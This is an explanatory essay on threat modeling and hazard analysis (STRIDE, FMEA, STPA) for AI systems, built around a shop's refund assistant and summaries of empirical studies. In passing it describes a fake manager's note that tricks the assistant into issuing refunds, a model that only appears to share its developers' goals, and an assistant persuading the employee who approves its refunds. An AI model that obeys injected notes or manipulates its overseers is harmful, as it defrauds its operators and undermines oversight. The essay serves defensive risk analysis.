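A team that skips threat modeling may be making a sensible choice. The analysis takes hours whether or not anyone attacks the system. Someone testing the finished product may find the same flaws, and standard defenses stop many attacks that nobody on the team has thought of. On this view, it can be reasonable for engineers to skip the 35 questions about the refund assistant and spend the time testing it instead.

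The argument for skipping threat modeling is strongest for a small program made of familiar parts, where a failure would do little harm. For anything larger, it depends on how many problems a team would find for the time it spends, and whether other checks would have caught them anyway.

### What a team finds and what it misses

The most detailed figures come from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, in which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students use STRIDE on a system for publishing digital newspapers. The students worked in teams of about four, with a catalog of typical threats to prompt them. The researchers judged every threat the teams reported. They counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalog and applied to the system but the team did not report it.

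| Average | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Hours of work per team | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Correct threats per hour, without the write-up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Applicable threats that the team missed | 64% | 69% |

Counting time spent on the write-up, the first ten teams found 0.9 correct threats per person-hour. At €100 an hour, that is about €111 per threat, which is cheap if even a few of the threats could cost a company thousands. But the teams missed about two thirds of the threats they could have found. One team found 53 and missed only two, but it had the smallest diagram and also reported 15 wrong threats. Another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more threats.

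A team that skips the analysis misses all of these threats, so a low success rate doesn't by itself justify skipping. But it does mean the hours spent on analysis provide less protection than a long list of threats suggests. The threats also differ in importance, so a team could miss two thirds of a catalog and still find the ones that matter.

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, with seven professionals from the automotive industry. Two teams analyzed a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. One applied STRIDE to each element of the diagram. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant in which the team first decides which assets matter most and then follows them through the system.

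| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 |
| Threats written down | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The vague entries included "The phone can be hacked", with no explanation of how. The STRIDE team had experience with threat analysis but missed at least half of the high-priority threats. It found four, and the eSTRIDE team found those four and four more.

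The hourly rates are for whole teams. Per person, they are 1.0 and 0.65 correct threats per hour, close to the students' 0.9. The comparison is rough because the systems and scoring differed, but it gives no sign that professionals work much faster than students.

With one team per method, the difference could be due to the people. In a longer version of the study, Tuma and colleagues added a second automotive company, whose staff were security novices, for a total of 15 participants. The two methods again produced about the same number of threats in the time available, and eSTRIDE again produced twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results. This counts against the advice that an expert should lead every session, though 15 people are too few to settle the question.

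Other changes to the method seem to matter less. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) compared applying STRIDE to each component separately with applying it to pairs of interacting components. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* reports that neither experiment found a significant difference in how many correct threats teams found per hour or in the share of their reported threats that were correct. However, the replication did not establish that the variants are equally good.

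### Whether the diagram is worth drawing

Some of the Norwegian company's teams spent more than ten hours on a diagram, so leaving it out could save a team a lot of time. *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 24 students answered six questions about each of two applications, such as whether certain connections were encrypted. Each student had a data flow diagram for one application and only the code and a short description for the other.

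Participants averaged 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, and took about the same time (35 minutes against 34). They did best on a question about which services a component connects to, where the average score doubled with the diagram. The diagram did not make them better at pointing to the code that proved their answers.

Software had produced these students' diagrams from finished code and labeled the security features, so the students didn't have to draw anything. A team at a whiteboard has no finished code yet. The students also answered questions about facts of the system and didn't have to judge what an attacker could do.

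In a pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) gave 41 students descriptions of ten realistic and ten bogus threats in two scenarios and asked which were realistic. Students who had only the descriptions recognized 7.4 realistic threats on average and accepted 3.1 bogus ones. Those who also had a diagram recognized 6.0 and accepted 3.5. Other groups had help from a language model. Overall, the diagram made no significant difference to how many bogus threats students accepted or how many realistic ones they rejected.

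This doesn't show that diagrams are useless for threat modeling, because each description already named the affected components, so the students had less need to look them up, and nobody had to think of a threat. An earlier pair of experiments is also inconclusive. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) reports that Labunets and colleagues first found a visual method of risk assessment more effective than a textual one for identifying threats, but a replication found the two equivalent.

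A diagram probably helps people learn how a system fits together, but there is little evidence that it helps them judge a threat once someone has described it. A team that already knows its system well could reasonably make do with a rough sketch.

### Whether testing would catch the same flaws

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which generates STRIDE threats, on diagrams of two applications deliberately built with many security flaws. An expert found that the tool's threats described 39 of the 70 known flaws, or 56 percent. The scoring did not penalize irrelevant threats.

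One of the applications is a bank with an AI customer support feature. The tool covered none of the ten flaws in that feature, which suggests that a stock list of threats may not reveal the problems with a shop's refund assistant.

The result shows how many known flaws a design analysis can anticipate. To argue for skipping the analysis, we would need to know what share of its findings testing would have caught anyway, and none of these studies measured that. That share probably varies a lot between threats. A tester who knows about prompt injection would likely try something like the fake manager's note. Far fewer testers would block the refund service's bookkeeping entry and then claim the same refund again, because they would first have to suspect that this flow mattered.

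Testing also comes late. If it reveals the fake-note attack a week before launch, the shop has to either delay or launch with a known vulnerability.

Some evidence suggests that people don't think of the standard defenses on their own. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues asked four teams to write requirements for login and access before using STRIDE. All four assumed that some kind of login existed. After the STRIDE analysis, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that time out, and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. But this was also their second try at the problem, which might have helped with any method. The researchers treat the improvement as a preliminary observation.

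### What happened in New York

The best evidence that threat modeling improves security in a working organization comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught 25 of its 67 staff a method called Center of Gravity, as they describe in *The Battle for New York*. Before that, the staff relied mainly on commercial security products and on city and industry guidelines.

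Center of Gravity comes from military planning. Each person states a goal, lists the assets that support it, and picks the one that everything else depends on. At the refund shop, this might be the order database. The person then works out what that asset needs to function, how those things could be taken away, and by whom or what, and writes a defense plan. Participants had a one-hour class and a one-hour individual session, in which they took about 37 minutes on average to write a plan.

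The 25 plans contained 147 defenses. According to the participants, 33 percent were new, 31 percent improved on something the organization already had, and 36 percent were already in place. Two senior leaders judged 16 of the plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. After 30 days, 20 participants were using ideas from the method in their daily work. Four of the other five said they were too busy with urgent tasks, and the fifth wanted more training.

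After 120 days, the researchers used the organization's logs and reports to check three of the new defenses:

- Staff had installed 1,331 sensors, programs that watch for suspicious activity, on computers that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors detected 541 intrusion attempts, which staff could then stop.
- Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts.
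- A 24-hour bug bounty, in which outside researchers look for flaws, turned up three unknown flaws in a public web server. Staff fixed them.

These benefits are real, but each came from an ordinary security measure. The sensors would have detected the same 541 attempts if a manager had ordered them for some other reason. Testers found the web server flaws, which supports part of the case for skipping. Still, threat modeling led the organization to take these measures. Stevens and colleagues stress that the organization had not taken them before, although it followed the applicable standards, which counts against relying on standards alone.

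It is harder to tell how much threat modeling itself contributed, because the researchers taught only one method and had no comparison group. Staff who had spent the same two hours going through a list of common defenses might also have asked for multi-factor authentication. The participants were also volunteers who knew what the researchers hoped to find, though the researchers tried to reduce that influence by staying away for 30 days before the follow-up survey.

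The participants were also security staff and people who supported them, not engineers building a product. They averaged nearly 15 years' experience in IT and security. Protecting the city was already their job, and their leaders tracked the new defenses on a board of urgent priorities. A product team has new features to deliver and often lacks the incentive to act on what it finds. The study therefore shows what threat modeling can do when the organization follows up, which the Dutch and Norwegian organizations often failed to do.

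The work required is also easy to understate. Stevens and colleagues present the results as achievable with existing resources and two hours of training per person, but someone also had to install 1,331 sensors and fix a web server.

### When skipping pays

The earlier calculation for the refund assistant assumed that the analysis would reveal the fake-note attack and that nothing else would. Both assumptions favored doing the analysis. Suppose the analysis takes 20 of the 60 hours of work (€2,000) and the extra checks take the other 40 (€4,000). The shop builds the checks only if somebody finds the attack. The expected loss from the attack is still €20,000, so finding it when it would otherwise go unnoticed is worth €16,000 after paying for the checks.

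Let *r* be the chance that the analysis finds the attack, and let *t* be the chance that testing would have caught it before launch. The shop's expected gain from the analysis is *r*(1 − *t*) × €16,000 − €2,000.

The first ten student teams found 36 percent of applicable threats, so 0.36 is a rough guess for *r*. If testing would never catch the attack, the shop gains €3,760 from the analysis. If testing would catch it half the time, the gain falls to €880. If testing would catch it more than about 65 percent of the time, the shop does better to skip the analysis.

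A smaller possible loss changes the answer more. If the fraudsters could take only €50,000, the expected loss would be €5,000, and the analysis wouldn't pay for itself even if it was certain to find the attack. But a single analysis covers many threats. With *r* at 0.36 and no help from testing, it would pay for itself if the system had at least six such attacks and their losses added up.

Skipping threat modeling can be the right decision, and not only for hobby projects. It is hard to defend when a system is of a new kind, handles money or could hurt people, because the possible loss is large and testers have less experience of what to try. A team also needs a rough idea of the possible loss before it can justify skipping the full analysis. A half-hour interview like Mozilla's would provide one, so skipping the full analysis is much easier to justify than skipping the interview.

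### Awareness and documentation

Supporters also value threat modeling for what people learn from it. If developers think about attacks more often afterwards, the analysis may be worth the effort even when it finds nothing. The Dutch security staff called this a major benefit in interviews, but they were reporting their impressions.

The New York study did try to measure it, by asking participants to rate their own abilities. Immediately after the training, their average rating rose by 19 percent for identifying threats, 30 percent for mitigating them and 20 percent for responding to incidents. After 30 days the averages were still well above their starting levels, but only the increase for mitigating threats was statistically significant. Self-ratings can also rise without any improvement in ability. On a short test of the method's concepts, participants averaged 69 percent after the training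 and 78 percent a month later, although only 13 of the 25 could identify a critical capability, one of the method's basic terms.

In the newspaper study, the students found STRIDE fairly easy and didn't realize how many threats they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more correct ones. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that training should stress overlooked threats so that people don't trust their results too much.

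The evidence that threat modeling improves documentation is thinner. One participant in the Norwegian study valued the sessions for this, but nobody in these studies checked whether anyone later used the documents. A fair test would give new team members either the threat model or the usual documentation and compare how well the two groups understood the system.

### The same doubt about hazard analysis

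Safety researchers have raised a similar doubt about hazard analysis, which Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) summarize in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*. Provan and colleagues pointed out that little research examined what safety professionals do. Rae and colleagues then questioned the usefulness of some hazard analysis methods, because it is unclear whether and how practitioners use them. They also noted that companies seem to do hazard analysis mostly to comply with regulations, and called for safety research based on how people work in practice.

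If a company does hazard analysis mainly to comply with regulation, it can produce an acceptable analysis every year without anyone learning whether the analysis made the product safer. A consultant, one of the eight people Martelaro and colleagues interviewed, complained that some organizations do hazard analysis mainly to placate newer staff.

Not knowing how people use a method doesn't show that it fails. A company that analyzes its refund assistant only because a regulator insists may still discover that an employee can type 30 days instead of 60. That hazard is real whatever the company's motive, though the motive probably affects how hard people look and whether they act on the result.

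Direct evidence is also very hard to get when accidents are rare. Suppose two systems in a thousand have a serious accident each year, and hazard analysis halves this rate. Researchers would need to observe about 23,500 systems with the analysis and as many without it for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. This difficulty helps explain why the evidence is weak, but it doesn't show that hazard analysis works.

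Martelaro and colleagues respond to the doubt by trying to make hazard analysis easier to use. They believe that careful thought during design could have prevented many well-known AI failures. This is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it, and hazards are much easier to see after an accident. One interviewee had tried a new method at a company. The company liked the thinking it encouraged but found the method too complicated to fit the team's schedule.

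Researchers could run a smaller test, along the lines of the applications with known flaws. They could give teams the original descriptions of systems that later caused harm, disguised so that nobody recognizes the accident, and compare how many teams find the hazard with and without a formal method. That would take weeks instead of years, but it would show only whether teams can find hazards, not whether their companies would fix them.

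## How FMEA and STPA apply to AI systems

Researchers who want AI developers to borrow a method from safety engineering mostly suggest FMEA or STPA. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces FMEA to military equipment in the 1940s and to the Apollo program. STPA grew out of a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, after software had made many systems too complicated to understand one part at a time. The two methods lead a team to different problems with the refund assistant.

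### FMEA on the refund assistant

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, divide an FMEA into six steps:

1. List what each part of the system, or each step of a process, has to do.
2. List the failure modes of each function, meaning the ways it can go wrong.
3. Write down the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Write down the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur, from 1 to 10.
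5. Write down the controls that might reveal the failure and score detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means that the team would almost certainly miss it.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and start with the highest.

For the second step, it helps to ask whether a function might not happen at all, happen only in part, go too far or do something unintended. A team at the shop might list these three failures, among others. The scores are invented.

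| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a claim is in time | Refuses claims made between day 31 and day 60 | Customers lose money the shop owes them | An employee types 30 instead of 60 | Staff read complaints | 7 × 4 × 6 = 168 |
| Explain how to return an item | Tells a customer to mail back a laptop with a swollen battery | The battery catches fire in a delivery van | The model treats the email as an ordinary return | Staff read a sample of replies | 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 |
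| Tell the refund service to pay | Asks for the same refund twice | The shop loses the price of one item | The first request seems to have failed | The refund service checks for earlier refunds | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 |

By these numbers, the shop should deal with the return period before the battery. Most people would want to prevent the fire first, since it could kill the driver.

The product can mislead because the scores are positions on a scale, not amounts. A failure with an occurrence score of 4 does not necessarily happen twice as often as one with a score of 2. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers radiotherapy checks, calls the occurrence and detection scales "highly non-linear" but multiplies the scores anyway, for consistency and convenience. If each step on the occurrence scale meant ten times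 as often, the wrong return period would be 100 times as common as the bad battery advice. But a death is also far more than 10/7 times as bad as a lost refund. The right order depends on how many lost refunds the shop considers as bad as one fire, and multiplying the scores ranks the two failures without anyone having discussed that question.

Very different failures can also get the same number. Before the refund service had its check, paying twice might have scored 4 × 5 × 8 = 160, the same as the fire. Small disagreements can change the ranking. An analyst who scores the battery failure 9 for detection instead of 8 gets 180, which puts it at the top of the list.

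A simple safeguard is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, however low the product of its scores. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which uses FMEA to sort the failures of AI agents already in use, does something similar by sending the most severe ones to a person. Other researchers have tried to fix the scoring. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes work that uses fuzzy logic or machine learning to make scores less subjective. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measure the risk of a safety violation as its probability times its average severity. This avoids multiplying ranks, but a team rarely knows the probability before launch. A team that doesn't trust the scores can still use the list of failures.

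### STPA on the refund assistant

STPA has four stages, which Mylius (2025) sets out for AI developers in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The first is to name the losses and the hazards that lead to them. In the return-period example, the loss is that customers do not get money they are owed. The shop might also name a second loss, that it pays out money it does not owe. The hazard from that example, deciding claims on the wrong terms, can lead to either loss. So can a second hazard, that the refund system's records do not match the payments it has made.

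Next, the analyst draws the control loop. A controller is a person, team or program that gives commands, called control actions, to something else and receives feedback about the result. The refund assistant is in the middle of the loop because it both takes and gives commands.

| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in charge of refund policy | Write the assistant's instructions | The assistant | Customers' complaints |
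| The assistant | Issue refund | The refund service | Payments recorded in the order database |

The employee has to appear here because somebody must control the assistant, though the data flow diagram from the threat modeling session does not show her.

In the third stage, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard in four forms. For "issue refund", the answers might be:

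| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant issues no refund for a valid claim on day 45 | Wrong terms |
| Given wrongly | The assistant issues a refund because of a fake manager's note | Wrong terms |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant issues a second refund before the first appears in the order database | Wrong records |
| Wrong duration | The assistant stops after two of three monthly refund payments | Wrong terms |

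The last form applies only if the shop pays some refunds in installments. For a single payment, the analyst would write "not applicable". Analysts ignore existing safeguards at this stage, so the table includes the fake note even though the refund service's checks may now stop it. The timing problem is new, and it arises because the refund service checks the order database for earlier refunds, so two requests that arrive close together could both pass.

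The fourth stage is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. In the case of the valid claim on day 45, the employee typed 30 days, so the assistant has the wrong policy and refuses the claim. STPA also requires the analyst to trace the feedback that should have corrected the mistake. Here the customer complains by email, but the assistant replies by citing the 30-day policy again, and the employee never learns of the complaint.

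The FMEA gave this failure a detection score of 6 because staff read complaints, but the assistant now reads them. Changing the detection score to 10 raises the risk priority number from 168 to 280. A careful analyst could have caught this while filling in the FMEA's control column, but only if she thought to ask where complaints go.

The team can derive a safety constraint from this scenario: *when a customer writes again after a refusal, the message must reach the employee in charge of refund policy.* A plain forwarding rule in the email system would be safer than an instruction to the assistant, because the assistant itself may be wrong.

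### What each method found in image generators

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both methods on tools that generate images from text prompts. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such tools. The lead author then did an FMEA and an STPA on each of three stages. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, for a total of 60 to 72 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews.

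| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the tool | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence. Both analyses left out parts of the system. For example, the FMEA of an artist's work covered only three of seven steps, and the STPA of data preparation covered four of six control actions.

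With both methods, the researchers found that a filter for removing non-English text may also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The tool would then work less well for artists from those groups. The researchers had not seen anyone discuss this failure in image generators. Twelve of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical consequences, even though FMEA wasn't designed to look for them.

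The STPA also found problems between teams. The team responsible for ethical requirements might tell the product team too late what to filter out, and the product team might set the model's limits badly because it never sees what the filter for finished images catches. FMEA was better suited to examining a process step by step, for example by checking whether each filter removes too little or too much.

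The comparison can't show which method is better. The same person led both kinds of analysis, so a problem noticed with one method could easily turn up in the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and nobody checked how many real problems the lists missed. The study does show that one person can produce a plausible list in a day or two without knowing how the model works inside. A team unwilling to spend 14 hours on STRIDE questions might still be unwilling to do this.

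### Adapting STPA to learned components

An analyst can read a conventional program's rules to find out why it gave an unsafe command, but nobody wrote down the rules a trained model uses to make decisions. The cause of a bad decision may also lie in training that ended months earlier.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. All but two modeled only the system's operation after release. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and the layers inside the model. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake that learns from rewards. An STPA of the finished brake would not trace a failure back to, for example, an important goal that a developer left out of the reward, or a layer that passed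 on too little information about the road.

DeepSTPA's developers rate it as more comprehensive than STPA but also slower and more expensive. It also requires access to the training process and the model's layers, which the shop wouldn't have if it rented its language model from another company.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the task instead of the model. For a delivery drone, the phases are takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Testers put the drone into one phase, add wind, sensor noise or delays, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Developers then change the training and test again. The shop could test its refund assistant in a similar way, separately checking how it identifies customers, finds orders and decides claims when emails lack an order number or contain two claims. *RL-STPA* acknowledges that its method gives no formal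 guarantee of safety.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that the basic steps of STPA carry over to AI with some adjustments. They analyzed an alarm for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and the use of image generators for storyboards. One adjustment is to account for how a component's role in the control loop can change with the way people use it. The sepsis alarm is meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm in effect controls them. The same could happen at the shop if the person who approves large refunds has so little time that she accepts whatever the assistant recommends.

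### A pilot for frontier AI

Mylius argues that companies building the most capable AI models should try STPA, and recommends a pilot before any wider adoption. In the pilot, a company picks one scenario of severe harm it is worried about and assigns one or two people to analyze it. They ask colleagues who know the system how it works, draw the control structure, and list unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Then they compare the results with the risks the company had already identified. They also record how much the work cost and how serious the new scenarios are, so the company can decide whether to continue.

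Mylius expects analysts who already work in system safety to need a few weeks of training or self-study. A machine learning engineer would probably need longer.

As a demonstration, Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario about an AI agent inside a developer's own company and found technical, human and organizational causes of harm that the original safety argument had not made explicit.

Mylius's best evidence on how long STPA takes is a pilot at Google on the reliability of a service. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. According to Google, finding these earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", though this claim relies on hindsight. If both engineers worked half-time, the pilot took five months of one person's work, or about 800 hours. This is around 70 times as long as one of the image-generator analyses, so the time STPA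 takes depends greatly on how much of a system it covers.

Mylius also responds to the complaint that STPA involves too much process, saying that a company can restrict the search to one loss and reuse parts of an analysis for other products. This saves only so much work, because even a restricted analysis needs a detailed model of the control structure. Some critics find STPA subjective, and Mylius answers that expert judgment may be the best method available for severe harms that have rarely or never happened. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of experts more important.

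### Applications in 2026

The closest published parallel to the refund assistant is an example calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. Nobody attacks the system, and each tool does what its designers intended.

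The researchers adapt STPA by asking who the system affects and what those people value. If a user values privacy, leaking private information is a loss. They turn the losses into requirements, and the requirements into rules that separate software enforces whenever the agent tries to use a tool. A rule can forbid an action, require it, allow it without asking, or make the user confirm it. For example, one rule forbids the agent from putting private details in an email to someone who was not invited to the event.

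An automated checker run on the researchers' formal model of the agent quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is stronger evidence than a second language model's search for leaks would provide, because the checker explored every sequence of steps up to a set length. But the rules work only if someone has correctly labeled the private information, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent. The shop could use the same approach for its forwarding rule by requiring that any email sent after a refusal also go to the employee.

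Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI agents. They list 12 failure modes at four levels: single components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents and their governance. Each entry has typical causes, warning signs and controls, but no scores. One cause of unsafe actions is that the agent has too many permissions, and one control is an independent check that the agent cannot bypass, such as the refund service's new checks.

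They also warn against assuming that two agents built on the same model fail independently. Suppose the shop has a second copy of its language model review every refund, and each copy misses one fake note in ten. If the copies' errors were independent, only one fake note in 100 would get past both, but if both copies miss the same notes, one in ten still gets through.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, which is mainly a component failure in this scheme. The return-period example suggests that the component is only part of the problem, because the number of customers harmed by a wrong answer also depends on how soon someone who can correct it finds out.

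*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier AI company, using public documents. It found that a correct decision to stop a system can come too late if approval takes too long, and that published safety policies often don't name the person or team responsible for a control. Because the study relied on documents and a simplified model, it doesn't show that any particular company has these problems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to draft hazard analyses.

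### Whether a model has parts that can fail

A common objection is that engineers can't divide a model into parts with known failures, as they can with a car. A brake manufacturer, for example, can count worn brakes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an FMEA example in which the component is the training meant to make a model behave well, the failure mode is that the model only appears to share its developers' goals, and the occurrence rating is "low but non-zero". This fits the FMEA format, but nobody has a count of such failures to base a score on.

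For a related reason, Carlucci and colleagues decided against using FMEA. They were looking for harm from interactions between components, which a list of separate failures may not reveal.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues reply that much of the danger lies in the processes around a model, which a team can analyze without examining the model's internals. They concede that the internal structure of an image generator is hard to divide into components, and they left it out. Their reply works well for finding failures, because a team can recognize a wrongly refused refund without knowing what happened inside the model. It works less well for estimating how often a failure will occur. The shop could run the assistant on 1,000 old emails and count the mistakes, but the count would be little help in predicting mistakes on emails unlike those.

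### Whether a team can analyze unknown capabilities

Unlike engineers analyzing the safety of a valve, AI developers may not know what a model can do until they test it, and an update can change its abilities. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon therefore add loss scenarios in which a model's abilities, or people's uses of it, change faster than the safeguards. Pan and colleagues argue that any change to a model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate earlier evidence, so the team has to retest whatever the change affects.

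A team can also limit the actions a model may take instead of predicting its abilities. The refund service sends refunds only to the card used to buy the item, however capable the assistant becomes. Mylius adds that testing and STPA can inform each other. Analysts can learn from test results what the model can do, and testers can learn from the analysis which abilities would make an action unsafe.

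STPA analysts look for unsafe actions on the control diagram they have drawn, so they can miss hazards in channels the diagram leaves out. If a new version of the assistant can write persuasive messages to the employee who approves large refunds, the diagram may not show that channel. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer prompts for finding such hazards, including whether the AI knows more or works faster than the people controlling it. They also say that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard.

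### Whether the control loop includes society

Suppose 1,000 shops use the same language model and an update makes it misread delivery dates. If each shop gets five complaints, the shops may not notice a pattern, even though 5,000 people have lost money. To correct this, the control loop would have to include the model's developer and perhaps a consumer protection agency.

STPA can represent such a loop. Barrett and colleagues describe layers of control in which managers, executives and regulators stand above the people who operate an AI system, but they analyze only the lowest layer in detail. Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder and keep their analysis inside the company, because mixing the two levels would make the analysis too vague to produce requirements. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon draw several connected boundaries, each around a process that somebody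 can control.

These choices make the work manageable, but they also let a company leave out harm it doesn't want to be responsible for. The shop can avoid this by listing losses to customers and the public, including those it can't prevent alone. Different analysts will still draw different boundaries and find different hazards, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists, which multiplies the hours of work.

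Some very capable future system might be impossible to control at any level. Barrett and colleagues argue that drawing a diagram of its controllers could still help designers realize this and decide not to build the system. For that to happen, the analysis has to reach someone with the authority to stop the project.

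## What machine learning teams do instead, and why

Machine learning teams seldom do an FMEA or an STPA, but most check their systems in some way before launch. Of the eight people Martelaro and colleagues interviewed about hazard analysis, only one described a formal process that the company tracked. The usual substitutes are brainstorming harms, running tests, having people attack the system, and sending it for internal review. Some of these checks find problems that a hazard analysis would miss, so a team that relies on them isn't necessarily careless.

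### Brainstorming harms

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest description of this work. It draws on interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. These practitioners usually start by listing ways a system might hurt people. They read about similar technologies, imagine best and worst cases, or work through questions their company has written. Many would like to involve people from the communities a system affects, but do so only when they have the time and money.

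An hour of this at the shop might well turn up the fake manager's note and the burning laptop battery. The other hazards people find depend on who takes part. An ethicist told Rismani and colleagues that the team's American perspective weakened its analysis. One of Martelaro's interviewees worked with a designer whose colleagues left him out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". The shop would probably leave out someone from customer service, who knows what happens when a customer complains twice.

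Unlike brainstorming, an STPA requires the analyst to trace feedback, so complaints would come up no matter who took part.

### Benchmarks and subgroup tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring a model. A subgroup test compares the model's results for different groups of people. The shop could run the assistant on old emails and check whether it refuses valid claims more often when customers write poor English. A hazard analysis might lead the team to suspect this, but they would need a test to measure the difference.

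A test can't reveal a mistake that is also in its answer key. If the person writing the key copies the 30-day limit from the assistant's instructions, an assistant that wrongly refuses every claim made on day 45 gets a perfect score.

A perfect score also doesn't prove that the assistant is reliable. An assistant that gets 1 percent of emails wrong would still make no mistakes on a test of 300 emails about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. The test therefore can't comfortably rule out an error rate just under 1 percent, which at 10,000 claims a month means almost 100 wrong decisions. This calculation also assumes that future emails will resemble the old ones. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, conclude that developers can test the trustworthiness of general-purpose AI only imperfectly and can't guarantee it.

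Hazard analysis offers no guarantee either, but it can lead to a fix that works no matter how often the model is wrong, such as having the refund service check every payment.

Many product teams test much less formally than this. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly models that other companies supply. Twelve begin with "vibe checks", trying the product to see whether the answers feel right. One interviewee called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their purposes, and another said some teams launch without any evaluation.

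Larger companies have similar trouble. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, which drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there spent 76.6 percent of their evaluation effort on manual testing, and only 36.3 percent had proper ways to evaluate their products. Teams that build agents have more to test, because agents take actions as well as answer questions. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that quality checks are common but cover some parts of an agent's work much better than others.

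### Scores that nobody can act on

Seventeen of the 19 product builders had trouble turning test results into improvements. One team scored its product on groundedness, meaning whether its answers were based on the documents the customer provided. A team member asked what they would do if the score was 0.5. The best reply was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

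The difficulty is partly technical, because a low score can come from the instructions, the model, its settings or the search that finds the documents, and the score doesn't show which. Timing adds to it. A data scientist said that when problems turn up late, everyone says "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later", and then nobody ever pays for the fix. The Dutch security staff had much the same experience with their lists of threats.

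The same data scientist likes STPA because it makes failed tests easier to act on. He starts from what must not happen, derives hazards and then requirements, and ties every test to a requirement. When a test fails, he knows which requirement the product doesn't meet. At the shop, if a test complaint doesn't reach the employee in charge of refund policy, the team knows to look at the forwarding rule.

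This is only one person's account, but it suggests that hazard analysis can complement testing. A team can use the analysis to decide what to test and what to do about a failure, and use the test to measure how often the failure happens.

### Red teaming

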